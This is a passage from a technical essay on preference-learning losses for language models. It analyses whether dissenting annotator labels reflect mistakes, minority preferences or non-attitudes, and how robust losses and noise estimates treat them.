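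The redescending property can also make things worse for a minority. Suppose the model learns from most topics that people prefer long responses, so short responses start at a margin of −4 on a rare topic. Everyone who asks about that topic wants a short response. Under DPO, each of their labels has a weight of 0.98, and the labels soon correct the model. Under the implemented Hölder-DPO loss at γ = 2, the weight is about 0.002, and the model may never learn the exception, even though nobody disagrees about it.

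## Why a minority preference and a mislabel can look identical

Most public preference datasets have one label per pair, so when a loss gives a label less weight because it seems improbable, the evidence against that label comes from other pairs. Suppose Ben is the only annotator who compared two responses about a loan, and he chose the long one. The model gives his label a low probability because people who labelled other prompts mostly chose short responses. That is a fair reason to think Ben's taste is unusual, but concluding that he made a mistake requires a further assumption. Fujisawa and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and say that earlier work has relied on it implicitly.

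### From improbable to mistaken

Their theory describes a dataset as a mixture. A share 1 − ε of the labels comes from a clean distribution, and the remaining share ε, below one half, consists of clean labels that have been flipped. They assume that the model can represent the clean distribution exactly and, as mentioned in the previous section, that σ(g)^γ averages close to zero over the flipped labels. They call this second assumption tail contamination, meaning that flipped labels have almost no probability under the true model.

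Assumptions of this kind are standard in robust statistics and harmless for many measurements. If a clerk records people's heights in centimetres but accidentally enters a few in inches, the wrong entries are around 70 and the right ones around 170, so they are easy to tell apart. But a preference label has only two possible values, and the wrong one is often what someone else would have honestly chosen.

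On a 70/30 pair at γ = 2, that average was 0.21. For other pairs, suppose a share p of careful annotators prefer one of the two responses. Flipping a majority label produces a label with probability 1 − p, and flipping a minority label produces one with probability p. The average of σ(g)² over flipped labels is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is about 0.01 when 99% of people agree, and 0.16 when 80% do. The average over clean labels on the 80/20 pair is 0.52, so the flipped labels are less probable but far from negligible. The assumption holds only if people are nearly unanimous on nearly every pair, and an 80/20 pair violates it even if nobody makes a mistake.

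If the assumption does hold, it makes the contamination rate estimable without any clean data. A redescending loss ignores the flipped labels, so what remains looks like the clean distribution scaled down by 1 − ε. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore fit a scaling factor ξ along with the model, and take 1 − ξ as the estimate of ε. Write q for the probability that the trained model gives to a label, and M_k for the average of q^k over the dataset. After some cancellation, their estimator becomes

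ε̂ = 1 − M_1 · M_γ / M_(1+γ).

The printed formula takes the smaller of this quantity and zero, which must be a slip for the larger. If a share 1 − ε of the labels has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0, each of the three averages is 1 − ε, and the estimate is exactly right.

However, the estimate depends only on how much the model's probabilities vary, whether or not errors cause the variation. It equals the covariance between q and q^γ, divided by M_(1+γ), so it is zero when the model gives every label the same probability and grows as the probabilities spread out. Suppose that half of the labels have probability 0.99 and the other half have 0.5, because the model has no preference on those pairs. At γ = 2 the formula estimates that 16% of the labels are flipped, even though no label has a lower probability than its opposite.

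The method sorts the N labels by q and marks the lowest Nε̂, rounded down, as mislabels. With 10,000 labels and ε̂ = 0.23, it would flag the 2,300 least probable labels.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested the estimator and the rule by flipping labels at random in datasets where the right answer was fairly clear. With 40% of the film-review labels flipped, the estimate was 0.24 at γ = 2 and 0.44 at γ = 8, and the share of flagged labels that were real flips fell from 93% to 79%. The estimate depends heavily on γ, and choosing γ well would require already knowing ε. Both the estimate and the detection were nearly perfect on a curated set of dialogues in which GPT-4 had written the preferred responses. Few people would honestly prefer the other response in such a set, so tail contamination is a reasonable assumption there. That assumption is much harder to justify for Anthropic's original helpful-harmless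 data, where the estimate was about 0.25 without any added flips and nobody has a list of the true errors.

### A divided population and a careless one

In a hypothetical dataset, every pair has one short and one long response that are otherwise equally good. Of the annotators, 80% prefer short responses and 20% prefer long ones. Each annotator labels one pair and has a 5% chance of mistakenly marking the response they like less. The model's inputs include the responses' lengths but not the annotator's identity.

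Of every 100 labels, 77 are for short responses. Of these, 76 are correct reports from people who prefer short responses, and 1 is a slip by someone who prefers long ones. The other 23 are dissenting labels for long responses, made up of 19 correct reports from the minority and 4 slips by the majority.

The previous section's calculation for Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 implies that training to the end would make the model certain of the short response. Then q is 1 for the 77 majority labels and 0 for the 23 dissenting ones, the contamination estimate is 0.23, and the rule flags exactly the 23 dissenting labels, 19 of them (83%) wrongly. It also misses the one slip by a member of the minority, because that slip agrees with the majority. If the model were calibrated, with a probability of 0.77 for short responses, the estimate would fall to 0.15. The rule would then flag 15 of the 23 dissenting labels,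 and the selection would be arbitrary because all 23 have the same probability.

The filter catches four out of every five slips, but that figure doesn't count the minority preferences it also deletes. A dissenting label is more likely to be a slip than a minority preference only when the slip rate is higher than the minority's share of the population. With a minority share π and a slip rate e, the majority's slips make up (1 − π)e of all labels and the minority's correct reports make up π(1 − e), so slips outnumber preferences exactly when e > π. With a 20% minority, annotators would have to slip more than 20% of the time before deleting dissenting labels removed more errors than preferences.

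In a different population, everybody prefers short responses but carelessly marks the wrong one 23% of the time. Again, 77 of every 100 labels favour the short response. This time all 23 dissenting labels are errors, so the same filter, applied to the same data, makes no mistakes.

The two datasets have the same distribution, so any training method run on them produces the same distribution of trained models. This is true of DPO as well as losses designed to withstand flips. DPO learns 0.77 from both populations, which is slightly wrong for the divided one and very wrong for the careless one. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 77% more precise.

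Many other populations fit as well. In the table below, all five produce 77 labels in 100 for the short response.

| Population | Prefer short | Prefer long | No preference | Slip rate | Dissenting labels that report a real preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 100% | 0% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Somewhat divided | 90% | 10% | 0% | 16% | 36% |
| Divided | 80% | 20% | 0% | 5% | 83% |
| Divided, never slips | 77% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
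| Partly indifferent | 54% | 0% | 46% | 0% | 0% |

In the partly indifferent population, 46% of the annotators have no opinion about length and pick at random because the form requires a choice. Their labels are neither mistakes nor minority preferences. A better form would have let them say they had no preference.

### What anonymous labels determine

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this for a single question on which anonymous people must choose between two options. They describe the population with three numbers. The first, μ, is the share of labels for one option minus the share for the other, here 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54. The second, τ, measures lasting disagreement as the variance between annotators' average leanings. The third, α, is how often a person has no strict preference. They assume that people without a preference choose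 by a fair coin, which they describe as the most favourable case for recovering anything.

The labels determine only μ. With μ at 0.54, α can be anywhere from 0 to 0.46, and τ anywhere from 0 to about 0.71 − α. Each combination describes a population that would produce exactly these labels. The careless population has τ = 0 and the divided one has τ = 0.52, with α = 0 in both. Any test for telling them apart from anonymous labels must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two populations.

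Depending on the population, the right response to the disagreement is to remove the noise, serve the groups separately, or ask for more information. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions of all three kinds, with the same distribution of μ for each kind. Given 512 anonymous labels per question, a rule that used only those labels chose the right response about as often as chance. They add that lasting disagreement is not necessarily valuable. Ben's consistent misreading of the guideline, for example, would also increase τ.

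The labels don't determine even the average strength of preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* had already observed this, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that nobody can learn the expected reward from anonymous preferences. The running example shows why, if slips follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the careless population, a 77% chance of choosing the short response corresponds to a reward difference of 1.2 for everybody. In the divided one, a 95% chance corresponds to a difference of 2.9 for the majority and −2.9 for the minority, which averages 1.8. The two populations produce the same labels, but the average person gains more from short responses in the one where a fifth of people dislike them.

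### Assumptions that break the tie

To tell the two populations apart, a developer needs information that the labels don't contain. The simplest addition is the slip rate, which rDPO needs for its correction. For the divided population, entering the correct rate of 5% turns the observed 0.77 into the true majority share of 0.80. But nothing warns the developer if the rate is wrong. Entering 5% for the careless population produces a 20% minority that doesn't exist, and entering 23% for the divided population erases a real one.

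Knowing the rate also isn't enough to identify which labels are slips. In the divided population, every dissenting label has the same 4 in 23 chance, or about 17%, of being one. Correcting the overall share is legitimate, but a filter would have no grounds for deleting one dissenting label and keeping another.

Another way to decide between a minority preference and a mislabel is to assume that annotators are nearly unanimous, as tail contamination does. This requires no extra data, but it assumes an answer to the question at issue by ruling out a divided population before training begins.

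*What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares a painting that makes half of its viewers content and half sad with one that leaves every viewer torn between the two feelings. Standard training scores one prediction against one person's choice at a time, so it gets the same signal in both cases. The paper's method has a language model list the beliefs people might hold, estimate how common each is, and predict how people who hold it would answer. Training then compares the list with many people's answers to the same question, along with labels such as the annotators' demographic groups.

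Several lists can fit such data equally well. Li and colleagues choose among them by penalizing each additional belief, and the model's initial tendencies settle any remaining ties. If the labels about people carry information about who prefers long responses, a list with two beliefs predicts better, and this improvement can outweigh the added penalty. Without such information, as in the running example, a single belief whose holders choose the short response 77% of the time fits as well as two opposed beliefs and incurs a smaller penalty. The method would therefore select the careless population even if the true population were divided. On a synthetic benchmark where annotators followed known rules, the method recovered the underlying groups better than the alternatives did, so it is useful when the data contain information about the people.

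One could also assume that slips are equally common on all pairs, and look at pairs on which the two groups should agree. Suppose the dataset also contains pairs of equally long responses in which one response has an obvious arithmetic error. In the divided population, both groups prefer the correct response, so only 5% of labels on these pairs dissent, compared with 23% in the careless population. If the observed rate is 5%, slips alone cannot account for the 23% on the length pairs.

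This is probably the most useful of the assumptions that require no new labels, but it has two weak points. People may well slip more often when the choice is hard than when one response is plainly wrong. And the method needs pairs on which the minority agrees with everyone else. Suppose instead that the minority's rewards are exactly the reverse of the majority's on every pair. If d is the difference in reward for the majority and η the minority's share, the majority's preferred response receives a share of the labels equal to

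(1 − η)σ(d) + ησ(−d).

If a share η of annotators have rewards exactly opposite to the majority's, the probability of each label is the same as if everyone had the majority's rewards and a random share η of the labels were flipped. This holds for every possible pair, so comparing pairs can't distinguish the two cases. Real people are unlikely to disagree this completely, since they mostly agree that arithmetic should be right, but complete reversal may be a fair description of a narrow dataset whose responses differ mainly in length or tone.

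### Mixtures of groups

If the groups differ in a less regular way, the pattern of labels across pairs can still reveal the groups. In a Bradley–Terry mixture, each group has its own rewards, and the share of labels favoring a response is the average of the groups' probabilities of preferring it, weighted by group size. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call such models "notoriously difficult to analyze". A basic question is whether knowing every pair's share exactly would determine the groups' rewards and sizes.

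In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show that comparisons from a mix of two groups nearly always determine each group's rewards and size if people compare at least five items. They call this generic identifiability. Exceptions exist, but they form a set of measure zero, so rewards drawn at random would almost never be among them. Counting unknowns and equations gives some idea of why the threshold is five. With five items, each group has four free rewards, because only differences matter, and the size of one group is a ninth unknown. The ten pairs of items give ten equations. With four items, there would be seven unknowns and only six equations.

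The theorem is encouraging because it requires neither the annotators' identities nor repeated labels. But it requires the exact shares for all ten pairings of the same five items, and a preference dataset usually has two responses to a prompt and a single label. A reward model could compensate by treating similar responses as the same item, but then the evidence would depend partly on how the model measures similarity. The theorem also assumes that each group follows the logistic curve exactly. A small departure from the curve, such as a slip rate that doesn't shrink as the difference in reward grows, could look like a second group.

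Identifying a group in preference data does not settle whether its labels were mistakes. Suppose the analysis finds one group of 77% that always prefers short responses and another of 23% with the opposite rewards. Even if those numbers are correct, the smaller "group" could be annotators with a minority preference or a set of labels flipped by mistake, since both produce the same mixture.

### Asking people to choose from three responses

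Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that the problem comes from having annotators compare two responses, and that having them choose among three would solve it. In their model, each response has features, such as relevance and style, and each annotator has a vector β of weights on those features. The annotator's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its features. The aim is to recover the distribution of β across the population.

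In their counterexample for pairs, half of the population has weights β and the other half has −β. This is the reversed minority case with the minority at one half. Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, each response wins exactly half of the labels on every pair, whatever β is. The labels therefore look the same whether the population is split by strong opposite tastes, split by weak ones, or has no preferences at all.

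For choices among three or more responses, Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics under which one choice from each of infinitely many people is enough to determine the distribution. The theorem requires that extreme weights be rare enough, that the features of the responses be able to vary in every direction around zero, and that the responses shown to annotators not depend on their tastes. The rewards must also be linear in known features, which the researchers describe as a simplification that makes the analysis possible.

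Adding a middle option to the running example shows how this could help. Suppose everyone chooses among a short, a medium and a long response, and a slip is equally likely to land on either of the two unwanted ones. In the divided population, where people slip 5% of the time, about 76% of choices go to the short response, 21% to the long one and only 2.5% to the medium one. In the careless population, where people slip 23% of the time, the medium and long responses get 11.5% each. Nobody likes the medium response best, so people choose it only by mistake, and its share shows how common slips are.

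However, this works only because we assumed that slips fall evenly. If the careless annotators instead misread the instruction and mark the worst response, they choose the long one 23% of the time and never the medium one. A group in which 23% prefer long responses and nobody slips would produce the same choices. The econometric theorem avoids this difficulty by leaving out flips. It identifies a distribution of tastes by assuming that people's choices vary randomly around their own rewards and that no labels systematically contradict those rewards.

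The claim that three responses are necessary also needs some qualification, because Zhang and colleagues prove that pairs are almost always enough for two Bradley–Terry groups and five items. The two results are compatible because the counterexample is one of the rare exceptions that generic identifiability allows, and because Chidambaram and colleagues want to recover any distribution of weights, which is harder than recovering two groups. They also show that pairs are enough if each person labels enough of them and the pairs are sufficiently varied, but the number required grows with the number of parameters in the reward model, which makes this impractical for large models.

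In their experiment, they simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and had each user make a single choice between self-descriptive phrases. They then trained one model for each type of user the algorithm inferred. When users chose between two phrases, accuracy for the two opposed personalities was 52% and 55%. With three phrases it was 58% for both, while accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the users' true personalities reached 76% and 77% for the opposed pair. The third phrase therefore helped where the theory predicts it should, but closed only a small part of the gap.

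### Scores with a spread

A different idea is to let the reward model express disagreement directly. A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for a response, and in the Gaussian version this takes the form of a mean r and a standard deviation s. If two responses have means r₁ and r₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the probability of preferring the first is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

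where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A contested response would ideally get a large s.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairs cannot determine these means and standard deviations. Multiplying all of them by the same positive constant leaves every probability unchanged. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict a 76% preference, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Adding a constant to all the means also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but this is also true of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

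Their repair is to add coarse judgements of single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold t₁ and a higher threshold t₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the two probabilities of a yes. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements place a response above the lower threshold and 50% place it above the higher one, the response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If 98% place it above the lower threshold and 50% above the higher one, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 0.5. Two thresholds give two equations, which are enough to solve for the mean and standard deviation, and the scale is no longer arbitrary.

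The method from Fang, Han and colleagues corrects the scale of the spread in judgements of a response but doesn't reveal its source. Careless labelling and a real minority both increase the spread, and a single bell curve has only one peak, so it can't show that people fall into two camps. The method also needs extra labels that existing datasets seldom have. It generates them from an external reward model's scores or from ratings by a language model or human annotators, combined into one score per response. A score from one external model doesn't record how people divided over the response. The reported improvements on four datasets with split votes show that the variance is useful for prediction, but not that it measures disagreement between people.

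### Noise that varies from pair to pair

One could object that the careless population is unrealistic, since nobody believes that annotators err at the same rate on every pair. Annotators mostly make errors on long, difficult or ambiguous prompts, so a method that estimates a separate error rate for each pair might be able to find those errors without treating honest disagreement as error.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this more realistic view of noise. Each input x has its own error rate ρ(x), the probability that the recorded label differs from the true preference. The paper's method, SelectiveRM, works with ratings of single responses. It matches rated responses to the model's predictions, favoring matches where the two responses are similar in meaning and the rating is close to the prediction. It has to match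 only a set share of the data, so it leaves out the ratings that fit worst, which are those that contradict the consensus on similar responses.

But each input has only one true preference in this framework, and Pan and colleagues count an annotator's "subjective bias" as a source of noise, alongside fatigue and inattention. A minority preference, by definition, contradicts the consensus on similar responses. If the method had to match 77% of the labels in the running example, the easiest to leave out would be the 23 dissenting labels, 19 of which are correct.

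Allowing the error rate to vary between pairs makes the problem harder. Take any divided population, and let p(x) be the share of labels for the more popular response on pair x. A unanimous population that prefers that response and has an error rate of 1 − p(x), which is never above one half, produces the same shares of labels. Any pattern of disagreement can therefore be explained by error alone. With a constant error rate, the pairs with an arithmetic error could distinguish the two populations, because annotators who mislabel 23% of the time on length would also do so on arithmetic. With a varying rate, a unanimous population could mislabel 23% of the time on length and 5% on arithmetic, so those pairs no longer distinguish the two.

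Estimated noise rates for real datasets are therefore hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, on several datasets. It flagged 39% of the helpful-harmless data, for which Fujisawa and colleagues estimated a noise rate of about 25%. On SHP, another human-labelled dataset, it flagged 48%, close to the rate expected if people had labelled at random. Either of Cleanlab's figures could include any mixture of slips, indifference and conflicting tastes. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats a similar quantity more cautiously. Its method fits a scale but does not assume that the scale recovers annotation noise, since people may disagree for legitimate reasons.

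A varying error rate can help separate mistakes from preferences only if we restrict what it can depend on. A developer might assume, for instance, that slips become more common as responses get longer and annotators get tired, but that they don't depend on whether a response mentions family duty. If people then disagreed more about responses that mention it than about equally long responses that don't, the developer would attribute the extra disagreement to a difference in values. This assumption seems sensible for accidental clicks but is less safe for misread instructions, because an annotator who has misunderstood what "helpful" was supposed to mean will make errors that depend on content, as preferences do.

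## What annotators disagree about, and how much of it is error

With only one anonymous label per pair, researchers can't tell whether a dissenting annotator made a mistake or meant it. Repeated labels give better evidence. When several people label the same pair, researchers can read the two responses and look for reasons to disagree, and studies of this kind suggest that annotators usually have them. When one person judges the same thing twice and changes their answer, at least one of the answers probably didn't report a settled preference. Studies of these repeated judgments suggest that some annotators have no stable view.

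### Pairs with several labels

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets that consist mainly of real requests to chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs with four annotators each, who could prefer either response slightly or significantly, or call it a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

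A pair counts as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% do. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, so in most of MultiPref's diverging pairs only one side had a significant preference.

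Agreement between annotators was low in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 1 means that two annotators always agree and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. It penalises large differences more than small ones.

The original release of HelpSteer2 had only about 10,000 pairs, because its creators left out those with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues put them back. A developer who trained on the original release would have lost many contested pairs before choosing a loss, and could not have noticed this from the data.

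### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently labeled the causes in another 50 pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes for a pair was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

| Cause | What the annotators could disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
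|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | which of several valid readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | the quality of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | how much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | whether a request is too dangerous to answer | 16% | 0% |
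| Capabilities | whether the model should say that it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | one response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | how to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | false statements or broken text in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. In one verbosity example, the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. Earlier research had found that annotators favour long responses on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often differ on this, as Ana and Ben do.

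The frequencies also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection meant to provoke harmful answers, which probably explains why disagreements about safety and refusals are common there and rare in HelpSteer2. None of the ten causes covers Ben's belief that a good answer has to mention family duty. Apart from disputes about refusals, most of the list concerns taste and the interpretation of the prompt, so the study is better evidence for minority tastes than for minority values.

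### Whether a reason rules out a mistake

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". Their data support a weaker claim.

The last row of the table refers to faults in the responses, so it doesn't measure the share of disagreement due to careless annotators. In one HelpSteer2 example, a response to a mathematical question recommends an irrelevant algorithm. Annotators may disagree about such a pair because some missed the fault or because they differ about how much it matters. The disagreement between the accountant who noticed the wrong tax rule and the nine colleagues who didn't would belong in this row.

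The list has no row for an annotator who clicked the wrong button or misread the instruction. The researchers could hardly have identified such mistakes from the prompt, the responses and the labels, which were all they had. They could only judge whether a careful person might have chosen either response. Even if every annotator had labelled at random, many pairs would still contain one long response and one short one, and a researcher looking for a cause would find verbosity. The researchers coded only pairs on which annotators diverged. A useful control would be to apply the same coding to pairs on which everyone agreed. If 40% of those also differed noticeably in length, the 38% for verbosity would be little evidence that length causes disagreement.

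The share of diverging pairs is also a poor guide to the share of dissenting labels, because a pair with four annotators diverges if even one of them disagrees with the rest. If all annotators had the same preferences and each independently mislabeled 12% of pairs, about 40% of pairs would show a disagreement, ignoring ties and preference strength. For HelpSteer2, error rates between 5% and 9%, depending on the number of annotators, would be enough to produce disagreement on 24% of pairs.

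Kappa allows a higher error rate than the count of diverging pairs does, because mild disagreements reduce kappa but are left out of that count. Suppose that an error turns a preference for one response into an equally strong preference for the other, and that errors are independent and equally common for all annotators. If the better response is equally likely to come first or second, weighted kappa is then (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. If both published figures describe preferences between the two responses, e would be 24% in MultiPref and 19% in HelpSteer2. These are the highest rates this model allows, since any genuine disagreement, or any difference in how strongly people express themselves, would account for some of the low agreement.

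The study therefore shows that plausible reasons for disagreement are common, but it doesn't establish how many labels are wrong. The finding is still useful, because if almost every pair that annotators disagreed on had contained one obviously better response, labeling mistakes would have been the natural explanation.

### Estimates of 20 to 40 per cent

Noise rates between 20% and 40% recur in the literature on robust losses, but some are only experimental settings. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss that gives each token (a word or part of a word) its own weight, and tests it on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data after flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. These rates are reasonable for a stress test even if real data are much cleaner, so they don't estimate how many real labels are wrong.

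In *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, an early version of the ROPO paper, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer from agreement rates of 57% to 76% that roughly 25–45% of labels are noisy. The rates compare human annotators, the existing labels in a dataset of Reddit post summaries, and two language models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-Max. The humans judged 200 pairs and the models judged 1,000, including those 200. The range therefore mixes agreement between people with agreement between people and models, on a single summarisation task.

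The inference has a second problem. Liang and colleagues seem to have subtracted the agreement from 100% and rounded. This would give the error rate of one annotator if the other were never wrong. If both are equally careless, they disagree when exactly one of them errs, so their rate of agreement is

a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e).

Even if every disagreement were an error, two annotators who make errors independently and at the same rate would each be wrong 14% of the time if they agree 76% of the time, and 31% of the time if they agree 57% of the time. If one annotator is more careless than the other, their average error rate is lower. At 57% agreement, for example, one could be perfect and the other wrong 43% of the time, which averages about 21%.

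Careful annotators who made no errors would also show the same agreement if they split 86 to 14 on every pair of responses (for 76% agreement) or 69 to 31 (for 57%).

Liang and colleagues would probably not see this as an objection, because they use "noise" in a broader sense. They say that labels are unavoidably noisy because annotators' preferences differ, and they count ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. PORT also defines noise broadly. In one of its two noise models, a label counts as flipped whenever it goes against the response with the higher true reward, and flips become more common as the two rewards get closer. In one version of this model, labels follow the Bradley–Terry curve, so a reward difference of 0.5 gives a flip rate of 38%. Careful people could divide 62 to 38 on such a pair without anyone making a mistake. A noise rate of 25–45% in this sense may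 well be accurate for some datasets, but it is a mistake to read it as the share of labels that their annotators would take back.

### Labels with no preference behind them

Besides error, the sources of disagreement discussed so far have been genuine preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use decades of survey research to argue in *Position* that many labels reflect no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question twice, some time apart, their two answers were often only weakly related. Many seem to have had no opinion and to have answered because someone asked. Other people have relevant values but work out an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and might answer differently if the wording drew their attention elsewhere.

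Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of response, which they call non-attitudes and constructed preferences, from genuine preferences and from artefacts such as misusing the rating scale. They propose to tell them apart by checking whether an annotator's judgments stay consistent when the annotator sees the same item later, a reworded version of the request, the same two responses in the opposite order, or different items that involve the same value. A genuine preference should mostly survive these changes. They acknowledge that a consistent misreading of the criteria, like Ben's, would survive them too.

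Their evidence comes from two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a scale of about 100 points. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used an embedding model, which measures similarity of meaning, to find similar items that the same person had scored, and called two scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. This was true of 20% of 683 comparisons in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. (A robustness check with a much larger pool of PRISM comparisons, at the same similarity threshold, gives 55%.)

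These rates probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent comparisons in PRISM, only 65 involve identical responses, and a different response may deserve a different score. In 44 cases, the prompt, response and model were all the same, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

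The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they predictably classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels, because they looked only at cases with inconsistent scores.

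The PluriHarms analysis tests the effect of wording with seven pairs of prompts, three of which the researchers considered equivalent. On those three, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a rewording that the researchers considered equivalent. But the first version got an average score of 80 and the second 65, which suggests that many annotators saw a real difference between them.

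Another of the three pairs is more informative about slips. Both prompts ask for public facts about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, and both got an average harm score of 6. But five of the 100 annotators scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart. If one score from each of those five annotators was a mistake, about 2.5% of the scores were clear mistakes.

None of these percentages translates directly into a rate for preference pairs, because a preference pair records only which response an annotator preferred. Someone who scores two responses 87 and 80 today and 54 and 50 next month is inconsistent by the 15-point rule but prefers the same response both times. An annotator can also be consistent by that rule and still reverse a preference, since small changes in score can swap the order of two nearly equal responses.

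### Filtering by consistency

The paper's best-known result, on the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, uses a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme with at least five prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the annotator's scores within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of the same annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme had no visible effect on the scores.

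Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. The researchers then repeatedly sampled five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the threshold. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The appendix makes the 18.6% figure harder to interpret. The verdict changes on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators votes, and on 11 when only the less consistent half votes. If the 18.6% refers to the 17 prompts, there were about 91 prompts in total. If it refers to all 28, there were about 150, and removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict on only 11% of them.

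The measure itself is a bigger problem, because it compares scores for different prompts on the same theme, and those prompts may differ a lot in how harmful they are. An annotator who considers everything about privacy very harmful gets a low ratio, while one who distinguishes a dangerous question about privacy from an innocent one gets a high ratio and looks inconsistent. This could explain at least part of the link between consistency and strictness, since strict annotators' scores for a harmful theme bunch up near 100. Removing people with high ratios might then remove a more permissive view of harm along with the careless labels, which is what critics fear robust losses will do.

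Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They found that most annotators' scores varied less within themes than expected by chance, so these people were not answering at random. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so it is unlikely to come from a few identifiable kinds of annotator.

Their main objection to the pluralist literature still holds. Some disagreement comes from annotators with no preference, like those in the previous section who picked at random, and a developer could discard their labels without being unfair to them. But a robust loss is a poor tool for discarding these labels, because about half of them match the majority by chance and so look ordinary.

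### Mistakes that annotators share

All the calculations from agreement assume that annotators err independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe one way this assumption could fail. Annotation companies often employ many people under the same conditions, and some of the work involves distressing material such as abuse or self-harm. The strain might change what annotators prefer, either while they compare responses about such topics or when they move to preference work after content moderation. The paper suggests that strained annotators would favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation.

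Suppose that a share f of labels comes from annotators in such a state, and that the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting response by δ. The overall probability then rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50/50 pair becomes 53/47, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't correct the shift. Training at β = 0.1 would magnify it, as it does any other split, making the comforting response about 3.3 times as likely relative to the other response as it would have been without the shift.

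A large workforce also provides less information than its size suggests when annotators share the same conditions. For example, if 1,000 annotators are in groups of 200 and their labels have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, those labels provide about as much information as labels from 48 independent people.

All of these numbers are hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a shift among people who label preference pairs, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. Their clearest prediction is that annotators' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to disturbing content, but testing it requires records that only the companies have. Such cases are also hard to classify using the definition of a mislabel. A strained annotator may read both responses carefully, sincerely prefer the comforting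 one, and then reject that choice after a week's rest. Asking again under different conditions would show whether the preference lasts.

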